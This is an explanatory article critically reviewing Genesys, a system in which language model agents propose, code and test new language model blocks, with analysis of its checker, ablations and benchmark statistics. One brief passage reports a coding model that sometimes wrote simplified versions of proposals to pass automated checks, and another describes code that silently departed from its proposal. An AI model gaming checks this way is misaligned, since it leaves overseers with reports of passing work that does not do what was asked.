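# Genesys: a system of language model agents that designs new language model architectures

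## What Genesys searches for

Genesys is a research system in which language model agents invent, program and test new architectures for language models. An agent here is a language model inside a larger program that lets it act, for instance by searching the literature or running code. Junyan Cheng of Dartmouth College developed Genesys during an internship at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, with the institute's Peter Clark and Kyle Richardson. Their paper came out in June 2025 and appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

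In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) ask whether language models can carry out architecture research from idea to tested model, and improve on the transformer, the standard architecture since 2017. They chose this topic partly because its results are easier to check than those of earlier attempts to automate science. Systems such as the AI Scientist, which writes entire machine learning papers, pursue open-ended questions, and it is often hard to tell whether their findings are right. With a new architecture, researchers can see whether it runs and score it on standard tests. The topic is still difficult because the system has to draw on a large literature, ration expensive training runs and write code without a fixed list of permitted parts.

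### The block and the model around it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) writes this as $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. Its example is "I went to the", which could reasonably continue with "market" or "beach". To produce text, the model draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

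A model learns these probabilities in pre-training. It predicts the next token at every position in a large body of text, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it gives the actual next token. Developers commonly add a shorter round of reinforcement learning, called fine-tuning, as *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes. Genesys stops after pre-training, so the models it compares are trained only to predict text.

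The model first uses a table to convert each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The sequence of vectors then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block updates the vector at each position with information from earlier positions and returns a sequence of the same size. After the last block, the model converts the final vectors into a score for every token in the vocabulary. All the blocks run the same code, each with its own parameters, and Genesys redesigns only this code.

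Genesys starts its search from five human-designed blocks, called seed designs. Cheng and colleagues picked them from a library of 297 papers because each represents a popular or novel idea. The blocks differ mainly in how a position accesses the text before it.

- **GPT** is the transformer block. Its attention unit compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length.
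- **Mamba2** is a state space model. It carries a running summary of fixed size and updates it token by token, with the input determining what stays.
- **RWKV6** is a modern recurrent neural network, a family older than the transformer that also reads text through a running state.
- **RetNet** lies between these families. It weights earlier tokens by a factor that decays with distance, which allows parallel training like a transformer's and step-by-step generation like a recurrent network's.
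- **TTT**, short for test-time training, has the most unusual state: a small model in its own right, which the block keeps training while it processes the text.

### From choosing parts to writing them

Automated search for architectures predates language model agents. In classical neural architecture search, a researcher lists operations, such as attention heads and convolution kernels, and an algorithm searches for the combination that scores best. The algorithm cannot return an operation that isn't on the list.

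Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza developed in the early 1990s, searches over programs and represents each one as a tree. The formula x² + 3, for example, has a plus sign at its root and two branches, x² and 3. Mutation replaces a branch with a new one, such as 3 with sin x. Crossover replaces a branch of one program with a branch from another. The algorithm keeps the new programs that score well and repeats the process. In the classical version, the changes are random and come from a fixed set of operators. Most of the new programs are useless, so the method relies on producing a great many of them with little computation for each.

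If a language model writes the new branch, it can use any code instead of choosing from a fixed set of operators. Its changes are also better informed, since its training text and prompt contain the reasoning behind earlier designs. But each attempt takes much more compute, and the results will probably stay fairly close to published ideas.

Earlier systems had also used language models to search for better programs. EvoPrompting, by Angelica Chen, David Dohan and David So (2023), used a language model to mutate and recombine the code of small neural networks. FunSearch, by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2024), had a language model rewrite short programs for mathematical problems and used the best-scoring programs as material for the next round. Cheng and colleagues cite both, and take from FunSearch the practice of generating and testing candidates in parallel. Genesys also imitates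 the stages of research that come before coding, such as reading papers and reviewing a proposal.

### The objective

Formally, the task is a search over programs. If $B$ is the code of a block, its fitness is

$$F(B) = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathrm{Perf}(B, D_i, S_j)$$

where $D_1,\dots,D_M$ are benchmark tasks, $S_1,\dots,S_K$ are model sizes, and Perf is the score on task $D_i$ of a model of size $S_j$ built from $B$. The goal is the valid block with the highest fitness. Suppose there are two tasks and two sizes, and the smaller model scores 0.60 and 0.50 while the larger scores 0.64 and 0.54. The fitness is then the plain average, 0.57.

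In practice $K$ varies because the training budget covers only some designs at the larger sizes. Larger models tend to score higher regardless of which block they use, so the average may overstate the quality of designs trained at those sizes.

A valid block must meet several conditions. It must be differentiable, meaning that the optimizer can compute how a small change in each parameter would alter the result. It must also be causal, which means the output at one position cannot depend on later tokens. Otherwise, a model could lower its training error by copying the token it should predict. Automatic tests, which Cheng and colleagues call the symbolic checker, enforce these conditions before any serious training.

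### The interface and the unit tree

Every block must also have the same interface, $(X, Z) \to (X, Z)$. $X$ is the sequence of embeddings, an array whose three dimensions are the number of texts in the batch, the number of tokens in each text and the length of each vector. The block may change the numbers in $X$ but not its shape. $Z$ is a dictionary of named extras, such as memories, states and caches. It is empty when it enters the first block, and each block can add entries for later blocks to use.

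The smaller modules inside a block, its units, obey the same interface. A block therefore becomes a tree of nested units, which the paper calls a GAU tree, for "generalized autoregressive unit". The GPT block has this one:

```
GPT
├── RMSNorm (called twice)
├── MHA
│   └── RotaryPositionalEmbedding
└── GatedMLP
```

In the code that Cheng and colleagues print for this block, the root first passes $X$ through RMSNorm, which rescales the vectors to a standard size. It then passes the result to MHA, or multi-head attention, and adds the output to $X$. Next, it normalizes again, applies GatedMLP, a small network that works on each position separately, and adds that output too. These additions, called residual connections, are in the root's own code, not in the units below it.

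Every unit takes and returns the same kind of pair, so any unit fits anywhere in a tree as far as the shape of $X$ is concerned, but a unit may also need particular entries in $Z$. The attention unit, for example, stores two arrays in $Z$ under the names "input_q" and "input_k". The rotary unit, which encodes word order by rotating vectors, returns its results as "output_q" and "output_k", and attention discards the $X$ that comes back with them. The two units therefore exchange useful data only through names they share. If a unit moves to another block, the entries it needs may be missing, so the instructions to the coding agent require every unit to handle missing entries. This keeps the code from crashing, but it doesn't ensure that the unit still does anything sensible in its new place.

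### One mutation and one crossover

Genesys uses mutation for 75 percent of new designs, crossover for 20 percent and design from scratch for 5 percent. Crossover becomes available after 20 rounds and design from scratch after 30.

In the paper's example of a mutation, the parent is the RWKV6 block and the unit to replace is RWKV6Feedforward. The system removes that branch of the tree and leaves the others unchanged. An agent then writes a new unit, SpectralAdaptiveRWKV6Attention, which may have sub-units of its own. The root calls the new unit in the same place as the old one and gets back an $X$ of the right shape. Going by the names, this mutation replaces a feed-forward unit, which usually transforms each position by itself, with attention, which mixes information across positions. A classical search with separate lists of options for feed-forward layers and attention could not have made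 this replacement.

The prompts nevertheless favour small steps. They tell the proposing agent to pick a single unit, to affect as few others as possible and, if an idea needs changes in several places, to choose the unit that contains them all. The stated reason is traceability. If parent and child differ in one branch, a difference in their scores is evidence about that branch. For example, Geogate, one of the five designs that Cheng and colleagues later compared with human ones, is a GPT-style block with a new attention unit.

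For crossover, the system opens an empty tree, gathers all the units of two parents into a pool and requires the coding agent to build from that pool. The paper's example combines units from Mamba2 and GPT. In a hypothetical design of this kind, a new root could normalize $X$, apply Mamba2's state space unit where GPT would use attention, add the result back, and then finish as GPT does with a second normalization and GatedMLP. The child would read earlier text as Mamba2 does and process each position as GPT does. Classical crossover only moves a branch from one tree to another, whereas the Genesys agent also writes a new root, which can determine much of the design through the order of the calls and the placement of the residual connections.

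### Does every block have a unit tree?

Cheng and colleagues prove that every block has a finite unit tree, so a search over trees does not leave any out. The theorem applies to a programming language whose programs all map $(X, Z)$ to $(X, Z)$. The language must contain the identity, a program that returns its input unchanged, and running one of its programs after another must always give a program in the language.

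If a program is the identity or is atomic, its tree is a single node. Otherwise it is a chain of smaller programs, $P = P_1 \circ \dots \circ P_k$. Each of these has a tree by the same argument, and those trees become the branches under $P$. The code is finite, so the splitting ends.

The theorem is weak because it defines "atomic" loosely. A program that cannot be split counts as a tree with one node, and a programmer may also treat any module as atomic to keep the search from changing it. An undivided block of two hundred lines therefore satisfies the theorem. Someone could also split the code down to single operations, which yields its ordinary syntax tree. A division that helps the search lies somewhere between these extremes, but the theorem gives no way to find it. In Genesys, the coding agent decides where to split the code. Two agents could split the same block differently, so comparing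 designs by their units is less objective than it looks.

Residual connections are a further difficulty because the proof deals with chains, and the GPT root is not a plain chain, since it adds an earlier $X$ to a later one. The paper translates such functions into the standard interface, a step it calls lifting. For GPT, one unit could save $X$ in $Z$ before attention and another could add it back afterwards. The block is then a chain, but its tree has more units than the one Genesys works with. The theorem therefore shows that the format excludes nothing, but it gives no reason to expect that replacing one unit at a time is a good way to improve a block.

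In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues described each trained design by a list of its units, ignoring order and nesting, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict which of four fitness bands the design fell into. On 212 held-out designs, it was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common band. The list of units therefore carries a little information about fitness, but the classifier identified none of the eight designs in the top band.

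### What stays fixed

Everything outside the block is the same for all designs of a given size. They use the same optimizer (AdamW), the same filtered collection of mostly educational text, and the tokenizer of Llama 2, an earlier open model. A tuning program, rather than the agents, sets the number of blocks. It adds blocks until the parameter count, excluding embeddings, is within 20 percent of that of a GPT model of the target size, and it narrows the vectors if the count overshoots.

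These fixed settings make the comparison fairer in one respect, since a design cannot score higher through better data or more parameters. But the learning rate, which sets how large a step the optimizer takes, depends only on model size, so a good block that needs a different rate will score badly. The training procedure also follows that of Pythia, a family of transformers, so it may suit transformer-like blocks best.

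Genesys also doesn't search for hardware-level efficiency techniques such as FlashAttention, which reorganizes the attention calculation to suit a graphics processor's memory and gives the same output in less time. Cheng and colleagues list this omission as a limitation and explain that testing such techniques would require complex, hardware-specific evaluation. Genesys uses speed only as a cut-off, with the symbolic checker looking for blocks that need about five times the training time and computation of a GPT model. The fitness formula has no term for speed, so a block that trains three times as slowly as GPT and reaches the same accuracy gets the same fitness. The search therefore doesn't reward the seeds Mamba2, RWKV6 and RetNet for handling long texts more efficiently than a transformer, which is much of their appeal.

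## How the agents propose and write a new block

VQH, short for "vector quantized hierarchical", is one of the five designs that Cheng and colleagues later compared with human ones. It is a useful example because their appendix includes its proposal, review and code. A proposer and a reviewer settle on an idea, and then a planner, a coder and an observer turn it into a program. All five agents run on general-purpose models from 2024. Before each task, the system picks each agent's model at random from GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with odds that differ by role.

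### Choosing the parents

The system first picks parents from the evolution tree, the shared record of all designs. It ranks the designs by fitness and by confidence, the paper's term for the number of model sizes at which the verifiers have trained a design. In the experiments, designs in the top quarter for fitness counted as good, and those in the top quarter for confidence counted as well tested. (The pseudocode uses the median for both.) The two cutoffs sort the designs into four groups.

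Designers normally choose parents that are both well tested and good, meaning ranked in the top quarter. In 15 percent of draws, they instead choose designs that are well tested but not good. They leave less tested designs to the verifiers. Within each group, higher-ranked designs have priority, so most of the parents drawn from outside the top quarter probably rank just below it.

Larger models tend to score higher, so a design that the verifiers promote to larger sizes can rise in both rankings even if its block is no better than the others.

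At the start of a run there are few designs to rank, so the system draws parents from the seed designs. The chance of drawing from the seeds falls from 100 percent to 5 percent over the first ten rounds and then stays there. GPT accounts for 30 percent of these draws, Mamba2 for 25 percent and the other three seeds for 15 percent each. The system applies mutation to one parent, applies crossover to two, and creates a design from scratch when there are none.

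### The proposal and its review

The proposer receives the parent's unit tree, original proposal and test results. It also gets a random selection of four papers from the library, two of them with code, and two earlier designs.

Cheng and colleagues assembled the library of 297 papers by hand. Apart from a few classics, they chose recent work from leading conferences and preprints that had attracted citations or attention on social media. They found published code for 185 of the papers. They left out several topics, including caching, parameter sharing and optimization for particular hardware.

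The proposer can search for more material over several rounds. In each round it writes keywords for academic databases such as Semantic Scholar, a description of the passages to retrieve from the library, and instructions for Perplexity, a web search service built on a language model. The results disappear after each round, so the proposer has to copy anything it needs later into its notes.

The finished proposal resembles a short paper, with a motivation, related work, equations, pseudocode and references. The one for VQH combines three known ideas. The first is a gate that controls how much of the running state to keep at each token. It uses the current token to compute a candidate for the new state and a weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the state. The new state is a weighted average of the previous state and the candidate, so a weight of 0.9 gives nine tenths of the previous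 value and one tenth of the candidate. Vector quantization then compresses the state by replacing it with the nearest entry in a learned table. Finally, a hierarchical memory combines the current compressed state with those from one, two and three tokens back. The proposal's reference list begins at number 2, and two entries have a row of X's in place of a preprint number.

The reviewer runs its own searches and compares the proposal with similar earlier ones, including designs from the same parents, to catch repetition. It then scores the proposal from 0 to 5. A proposal needs at least 4 to pass; otherwise, the proposer revises it using the review. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 4 because the models gave high scores even when told to be strict, with a median of 4.2.

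VQH received a score of 4.5. The reviewer described the combination as new but raised concerns about its complexity and the information that quantization could lose. It also asked for benchmark results and ablations, although it had been instructed not to expect experiments at this stage.

### From proposal to code

The planner works from a list of units that still need code. For a mutation, the list starts with the unit the proposer chose to replace, and the agents cannot change the rest of the tree. For a crossover or a fresh design, the list starts with an empty root.

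The planner picks a unit and tells the coder what to watch for, but writes no code itself. The coder writes the unit and at least one test for it. If the unit is complicated, the coder can move part of the work into child units, which it only has to name and describe at first. The children join the list, and placeholders that return their input unchanged stand in for them, so the whole block can run before all its parts exist. In VQH, the root calls three children in turn, for gating, quantization and memory.

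The symbolic checker tests each draft, and the observer, another language model agent, rates the code out of 5 for quality, novelty and agreement with the proposal. If the draft passes the tests and the observer gives it at least 3, the unit joins the tree. Otherwise the tree returns to its last accepted state, and the coder tries again with the error messages and the observer's comments.

After five failures on a unit, the system abandons the attempt and returns to the proposal later. It gives up on the proposal after five abandoned attempts. The main run averaged 2.65 attempts per proposal.

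### The symbolic checker

The checker applies eight tests. The first two examine the text of the program, and the others run it.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Parser | The code is valid Python. |
| Formatter | The code follows the template for units and blocks. |
| Initialization | The program can create the block. |
| Forward pass | The block can process an input. |
| Backward pass | The optimizer's calculations can run back through the block. |
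| Causality | Later tokens do not affect earlier outputs. |
| Differentiability | The block is differentiable and has no unused parameters. |
| Effectiveness | A short trial training goes normally. |

To test causality, the checker runs the block on a sequence of $L$ tokens, changes every token after position $t$, and runs the block again. The outputs up to $t$ must stay the same. With four tokens and $t = 2$, for example, it changes the third and fourth tokens and compares the first two outputs. It repeats this for every $t$ from 1 to $L-1$. A block that averages over the whole sequence would fail. The test can only catch violations that show up on the inputs it tries, so a pass is strong evidence of causality but not a proof.

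The trial training lasts ten steps and uses WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The prediction error must fall, and the gradients, which tell the optimizer how to adjust the parameters, must not grow out of control. The checker also compares the block's training time and computation with GPT's on the same machine.

Ten steps are too few to reveal every problem. Cheng and colleagues note that some models diverge only late in training. In the main run, 6.3 percent of design sessions failed before producing valid code, and another 9.7 percent produced code that passed the checker but failed during verification.

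The tests also let through code that departs from its proposal, as happened with VQH. The proposal joins three memories end to end, which would make the output vectors three times too long, and the coder fixed this by projecting them back to the right length. But the coder also changed the gate, which in the proposal uses the state after the previous token. In the code, the "previous state" is an entry in $Z$, the dictionary that blocks pass along the stack, and the gate combines it with the current input position by position. The gate therefore carries nothing from one token to the next.

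That leaves the memory unit, which can move information forward by at most three tokens per block. A stack of 24 such blocks could reach back no more than 72 tokens, while attention can reach any earlier token. The proposal was meant to improve the handling of long-range dependencies. None of the eight tests would detect this problem, because none checks whether earlier tokens influence later ones. The causality test only rules out influence from later tokens. The observer is supposed to check the code against the proposal, but it accepted this code.

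Cheng and colleagues excluded GPT-4o from the coder's role because it had shown a cruder form of the problem. It sometimes wrote a simplified version of a proposal to pass the checks.

### Why write one unit at a time?

The case for generating a block one unit at a time rests on a calculation. Suppose that a block has $N$ units and that each attempt at a unit succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. A model that writes the whole block at once succeeds with probability $p^N$, because every unit must be right. If it starts again after each failure, it needs $1/p^N$ calls on average. A model that keeps each finished unit needs an average of $1/p$ calls per unit, or $N/p$ in total.

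With five units and $p = 0.5$, one-shot writing takes $2^5 = 32$ calls on average, and unit-by-unit writing takes $5/0.5 = 10$. Each one-shot call produces a full block, so the model writes 160 units to get five good ones, compared with 10 when it writes unit by unit. The gap grows exponentially with the number of units in the block.

Five units is a realistic number because it is the median for Genesys designs, but many designs reuse existing units, so the coder often has fewer to write. With two new units and $p = 0.5$, both methods take four calls. A stronger coding model would also weaken the case for writing one unit at a time. For five units, one-shot writing needs fewer calls once $p$ exceeds about 0.67, and at $p = 0.9$ it needs 1.7 calls against 5.6. One-shot calls are longer, but the coder doesn't have to reread earlier work in each one.

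The calculation assumes that retries are independent. In Genesys, the coder gets feedback on what went wrong, which should raise its chances on the next try. It may also misinterpret the proposal and repeat the same mistake, in which case further tries help little. The formula also understates how well one-shot writing can work, because it assumes that the entire block is discarded after any error. A language model can instead keep the draft and repair the faulty part, as a programmer would.

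A more serious assumption is that an accepted unit never makes a later one impossible to complete. The coder writes parents before children and cannot edit a finished parent while working on its children. Suppose the parent requires a child to return an entry that the child has no way to compute. The parent can still pass its tests with a placeholder for the child, but the child's chance of success is then zero, and the expected number of calls is infinite. Genesys can abandon the attempt after five failures, and the planner's instructions also allow it to send a finished unit back for refinement. The formula does not account for these impossible cases or the extra work of recovering from them.

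The method only loosely resembles the Viterbi algorithm, though Cheng and colleagues call it a "Viterbi-style search". Andrew Viterbi's 1967 algorithm decodes messages sent over a noisy channel. At each step it keeps the best path to every possible state, so an option that looks second best now can still be part of the final path, which is the most probable one overall. Genesys keeps a single partial block, adds the first unit that passes, and builds on it. It does not compare alternatives and cannot guarantee the best result.

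### Removing parts of the system

To measure what each part contributes, Cheng and colleagues gave 100 proposals from the main run to six versions of the system. The costs below are for model calls, apparently in dollars, and the last column is the share of valid code divided by the cost.

| Version | Valid code | Average attempts | Cost per design | Lines of code | Valid designs per 100 dollars |
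|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 2.6 | 15.0 | 181 | 6.1 |
| No unit-by-unit generation | 73% | 3.0 | 7.9 | 75 | 9.2 |
| No planner | 91% | 2.6 | 16.0 | 218 | 5.7 |
| No observer | 89% | 2.6 | 12.1 | 211 | 7.4 |
| No symbolic checker | 30% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 167 | 10.3 |
| Direct prompting | 6% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 49 | 20.0 |

The checker makes the largest difference, partly because "valid" means passing the checker's tests, and the full system keeps revising its code until it passes them or runs out of tries. The 62-point drop is still a useful measure of how well the coder can repair its code when it gets error messages.

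Unit-by-unit generation adds 19 points but almost doubles the cost per design. Cheng and colleagues say that their calculation explains these results, but it predicts fewer calls and lower token costs. The programs are also more than twice as long with unit-by-unit generation, so the cost per line is somewhat lower, at about 8 cents instead of 11. The method's benefit in this experiment is that the coder completes longer programs.

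With only 100 proposals, the differences between 92 percent and the results without the planner or the observer could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues argue that both agents matter in ways these numbers don't measure, such as the order of work and the novelty of the code, which may be true but isn't tested by the experiment.

The abstract reports an improvement of about 86 percentage points in successful design generation, which is the difference between 92 percent for the full system and 6 percent for direct prompting. Cheng and colleagues present this as an advantage of their genetic programming method over direct prompting. But the direct version lacks the planner, observer, checker and unit-by-unit generation. It also averaged only 1.1 of a possible five attempts, presumably because it had no checker to detect failures. The comparison is therefore mostly between a single untested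 draft and a system that tests and repairs its code. The 19-point difference is a better estimate of what unit-by-unit generation contributes.

### Valid designs per dollar

Genesys makes fewer and more expensive attempts than classical genetic programming. To defend this choice, Cheng and colleagues give a formula for the number of improvements that a budget $B$ will buy:

$$Y = \frac{QE}{c}\,B$$

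$E$ is the probability that a design is valid, $Q$ is the probability that it improves on existing designs, and $c$ is the cost of an attempt. Genesys's developers argue that the system raises $Q$ and $E$ by more than it raises $c$.

The paper's own figures for $E$ and $c$, however, show direct prompting producing more valid designs for the same money. With 300 dollars, the full system makes 20 attempts and gets about 18 valid designs, while direct prompting makes 1,000 attempts and gets about 60. By the formula, the full system is better only if its valid designs are more than about 3.3 times as likely to be improvements. This ratio is rough because direct prompting's success rate is based on only six valid designs in 100 attempts.

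Cheng and colleagues reply that the simpler versions often produce trivial code, such as basic convolutional networks, an older and simpler kind of architecture. Code from direct prompting averages 49 lines, compared with 181 for the full system and 220 for the human-written code in the library. This argument is reasonable, and a factor of 3.3 in $Q$ is plausible if most of the short programs are standard textbook networks. But length is a weak measure of quality, and the experiment tests only whether the code is valid, so it gives no value of $Q$ for either method.

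The paper's theory also assumes that designs improve as the agents spend more tokens on them. In the main run, the correlation between a design's cost and its fitness was only 0.04. This doesn't support the assumption, but it doesn't refute it either, because difficult proposals need more repairs, which raise their cost.

A better defence of the full system is that proposals and training also cost money. In the main run, a proposal cost 6.09 dollars on average, compared with 30 cents for a direct attempt at the code. If every attempt needs a new proposal, a valid design costs about 107 dollars with direct prompting and 23 with the full system. If the direct method could instead keep retrying the same proposal with a 6 percent chance each time, the cost would fall to about 11 dollars. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since the six successes may well have come from the easiest proposals.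 Measuring the fitness of a valid design also requires a training run, so if a method produces many trivial blocks, the money it saves on code goes to graphics processors to train them.

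## How designs are trained and how the best compare with human designs

Even a valid design has to be trained before anyone can tell whether it is good. Training a thousand designs at a useful size would cost too much, so Genesys trains most of them only as very small models and a few as larger ones. Cheng and colleagues call this schedule the ladder of scales.

### The ladder of scales

| Parameters | Training runs | Tokens per run |
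|---|---|---|
| 14 million (14M) | 1,000 | 0.7 billion |
| 31M | 400 | 1.2 billion |
| 70M | 150 | 2.1 billion |
| 125M | 40 | 2.5 billion |
| 350M | 5 | 50 billion |

Runs at larger sizes become available gradually, with every 100 runs at 14M parameters allowing 40 at 31M, 15 at 70M and 4 at 125M. Without this rule, early designs could use up all the larger runs before the search had found anything better. The five runs at 350M seem to belong to the final comparison with human designs, since the detailed search settings stop at 125M.

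A free verifier usually picks a design that ranks in the top quarter for fitness but has been trained at few model sizes. In 15 percent of draws, it picks one that has low fitness and has also been trained at few sizes. It then trains the design at the smallest size that is still open and that the design hasn't been trained at. The paper estimates that, for a plain GPT, a 14M-parameter run takes about seven minutes on a machine with eight A6000 graphics processors, and a 125M run takes almost two and a half hours. All the runs up to 125M would take one such machine 17 days. Genesys had eight machines for training.

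The training text is about 34 billion tokens selected from SmolLM, a public collection of text for training small models. Web pages rated highly for educational value make up 70 percent, and most of the rest is synthetic textbooks, Python code and mathematics. Small models learn faster from such text, so training runs can be shorter. The verifiers stop a run if the prediction error or the gradients explode, or if a step takes about ten times as long as GPT's. A design counts as faulty only after more than three machines have reported it, because machines sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the design.

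The ladder works only if designs rank in roughly the same order at every size. A block that does badly at 14M has little chance of reaching 125M, however good it would be there. To support this assumption, Cheng and colleagues point to scaling laws, the regular fall in prediction error as models get more parameters and data, and show that most Genesys designs follow them. But the designs could all improve with size and still change order. A 2022 study they cite, by Yi Tay and colleagues at Google, found that the best architecture can differ with size.

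The ten models in the final comparison give a little evidence on whether rankings carry over to larger sizes. They partly do from 125M to 350M, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One Genesys design, HMamba, falls from first place to fifth, and GPT rises from fifth to second. The paper has no such comparison for the step from 14M to 31M, where the ladder drops the most designs.

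### Does the search improve its designs?

Cheng and colleagues measured progress by averaging the fitness of groups of 50 designs, moving forward 25 designs at a time. They compared the full system with four reduced versions over the first 300 designs. One had no access to the literature, and one chose parents at random, without test results. The other two could use only the five seeds as parents, though agents in one of them could still read the new designs as references.

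| Version | Fitness gain | Peak fitness | Largest fall | Failed training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10% | 61.0 | 0.38% | 8.6% |
| No literature | 3.37% | 60.3 | 0.62% | 7.7% |
| No test feedback | 2.20% | 60.3 | 1.10% | 27.3% |
| Seeds as parents, new designs as references | 2.81% | 60.7 | 2.46% | 23.7% |
| Seeds as parents only | 0.01% | 59.5 | 0.76% | 21.1% |

The gains appear to be percentages of the starting fitness, not points, because the full system's peaks after 300, 500 and 1,000 designs then all give the same starting fitness of about 58.6. A gain of 4.10 percent would then be about 2.4 points. Over 1,000 designs, the full system gained 7.13 percent, or about 4.2 points, and was levelling off by the end.

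The paper reports no repeated runs for any version, so it does not directly measure how much the results would vary by chance. Fitness has a standard deviation of 4 points among designs, which gives a rough estimate of the standard error: about 0.6 points for the average of 50 designs and about 1.1 points for the difference between two versions' gains. The literature's apparent benefit is only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

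The evidence for test feedback is better, because the gap widened as the search continued. After 500 designs, the full system had gained 5.87 percent and the version without feedback 1.69 percent. The result for the seeds-only version is also believable, since each of its designs is a single step from a human one, so improvements cannot build up. But the version that could read new designs without using them as parents had a higher peak gain than the full system, 4.61 percent against 4.16, though its gain later fell. The paper's text mistakenly gives the full system the highest figure.

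Cheng and colleagues also varied the group size and the step between groups, and the full system mostly kept its lead over the version without feedback, so the result does not depend on one way of averaging. However, this check cannot replace a second run, because all the averages come from the same two searches.

The meaning of the fitness numbers is also unclear. The verifiers score each model on 29 benchmarks. Over the whole search, the mean scores on these benchmarks average about 34 percent, but the designs' mean fitness is 61. Fitness in the experiments therefore can't be the plain average of all 29 scores that the paper's formula suggests, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

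Many of the 29 benchmarks gave the search almost no information. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four continuations of a text, the average score was 26.1 percent and the highest was 26.5, while guessing gives 25. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the average rounded to 0.0 percent and the best run reached 1.3. The small models and short runs probably explain much of the low scores. The scoring may also have been faulty, since at least one run got 100 percent on BLiMP, a grammar test on which no 350M model later scored above 94.

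### The five finalists

For the final comparison, Cheng and colleagues took the top five designs from the full search:

- **VQH** combines a selective gate, vector quantization and a hierarchical memory.
- **HMamba** is a variant of Mamba2 with two Mamba layers and a hierarchy of states, intended to carry information over longer distances.
- **Geogate** is a transformer block with a new attention unit, intended to correct biases that come from a token's position.
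- **HippoVQ** is a recurrent design. It summarizes earlier text with polynomials, compresses the result by vector quantization and keeps more detail about events it rates as important.
- **SRN** extends RetNet with a unit for processing a continuous stream of text.

These descriptions come from the agents' own documents, and the code need not match them, as VQH showed.

The human designs were the five seeds, with RWKV7 in place of the older RWKV6. Each of the ten designs was trained on 25 billion tokens at 125M parameters, ten times as many as in the search, and on 50 billion tokens at 350M. The table gives the average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

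| Design | Origin | 125M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geogate | Genesys | 57.66 | 61.81 |
| GPT | human | 57.04 | 61.78 |
| Mamba2 | human | 58.37 | 61.45 |
| RWKV7 | human | 56.77 | 61.14 |
| HMamba | Genesys | 58.39 | 60.61 |
| HippoVQ | Genesys | 57.06 | 59.80 |
| RetNet | human | 55.94 | 59.78 |
| TTT | human | 55.66 | 59.71 |
| SRN | Genesys | 55.72 | 59.57 |
| VQH | Genesys | 56.21 | 59.05 |

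A Genesys design has the best average at both sizes, by 0.02 points at 125M and 0.03 at 350M. As a group, the Genesys designs average slightly higher than the human designs at 125M (57.0 against 56.8) and lower at 350M (60.2 against 60.8).

The abstract's main claim is that the best designs "outperform GPT2, Mamba2, etc., on 6/9 common benchmarks". This count compares the best score from five Genesys designs on each task with the best from five human designs, so the best score can come from a different design each time. The Genesys group leads on six tasks at 350M parameters, the size behind the claim, and on seven at 125M. The six wins at 350M are spread over all five Genesys designs. At that size, Geogate beats GPT on five tasks, and no Genesys design beats either GPT or Mamba2 on more than five. At 125M, HMamba beats GPT on six tasks and Mamba2 on six.

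If the two groups were equally good, each would have an even chance of holding the top score on any task. A given group would then lead on at least six of nine tasks about 25 percent of the time, and on at least seven about 9 percent of the time. Leading on six or seven tasks is therefore not strong evidence that the Genesys group is better.

### How much of the difference is noise?

The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, but the number of questions in each benchmark is enough for a rough calculation. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

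$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, has 71 questions, so a model that answers 60% of them correctly has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. The standard error is about 3 points for RTE and WSC, which have fewer than 300 questions each, and about 0.1 for BLiMP, which has 65,000. For the average of all nine tasks, it is about 0.9 points, calculated by adding the squares of the tasks' standard errors, taking the square root and dividing by nine.

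The leads of 0.02 and 0.03 points are therefore far too small to show that one design is better than another. One answer on WNLI changes the score on that task by 1.4 points and the average by 0.16, so a single extra mistake there would have put Geogate behind GPT and HMamba behind Mamba2. The standard error of the difference between two models' averages is at most about 1.3 points, and somewhat less in practice because the models answer the same questions. Even the 2.8-point gap between the best and worst of the ten models at 350M is only about twice that. Retraining the same design from a different random start would add further variation, and the paper reports just one score per design and size.

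One of the printed scores must also be wrong. SRN's WNLI score of 65.52 percent, the highest at 350M, is impossible because the test has 71 questions, so 46 correct answers give 64.79 percent and 47 give 66.20. If the true score is either of these, the count of six still holds, because HMamba also scored 64.79 and no human design scored higher.

MRPC has a different problem, which is that a model can score 68.38 percent by always answering "yes". The task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and they do in 279 of the 408 pairs. GPT and RWKV7 have this score at 350M, as do RWKV7, HMamba and HippoVQ at 125M, so they probably answered "yes" every time, or nearly every time. Geogate got one more answer right at both sizes, for a score of 68.63 percent, and that answer accounts for one of its five wins over GPT.

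A model's tendency to answer "yes" can also decide the ranking. At 125M parameters, HMamba beats Mamba2 by 5.4 points on MRPC, which adds 0.6 points to its average. Its overall lead is only 0.02 points, so Mamba2 would rank higher without MRPC.

### The choice of designs and tasks

The finalists were chosen for their scores in the search, and all nine tasks in the final comparison were among the 29 benchmarks used there. With about a thousand designs, some of the top scores are partly luck. Retraining the finalists removes the luck of a particular training run, but a design that happens to suit these questions keeps that advantage, and the human designs did not go through the same selection. Benchmarks not used in the search would have avoided this problem.

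The choice of tasks may also have helped the Genesys designs. Cheng and colleagues kept a benchmark if its scores in the search had a standard deviation above one percentage point, its best score was at least 5 percent above random, and it had more than 200 questions. They made an exception for WNLI because its scores varied a lot and it is widely used. The first two rules are sensible in principle, since a benchmark cannot separate good designs from bad ones if every model is guessing.

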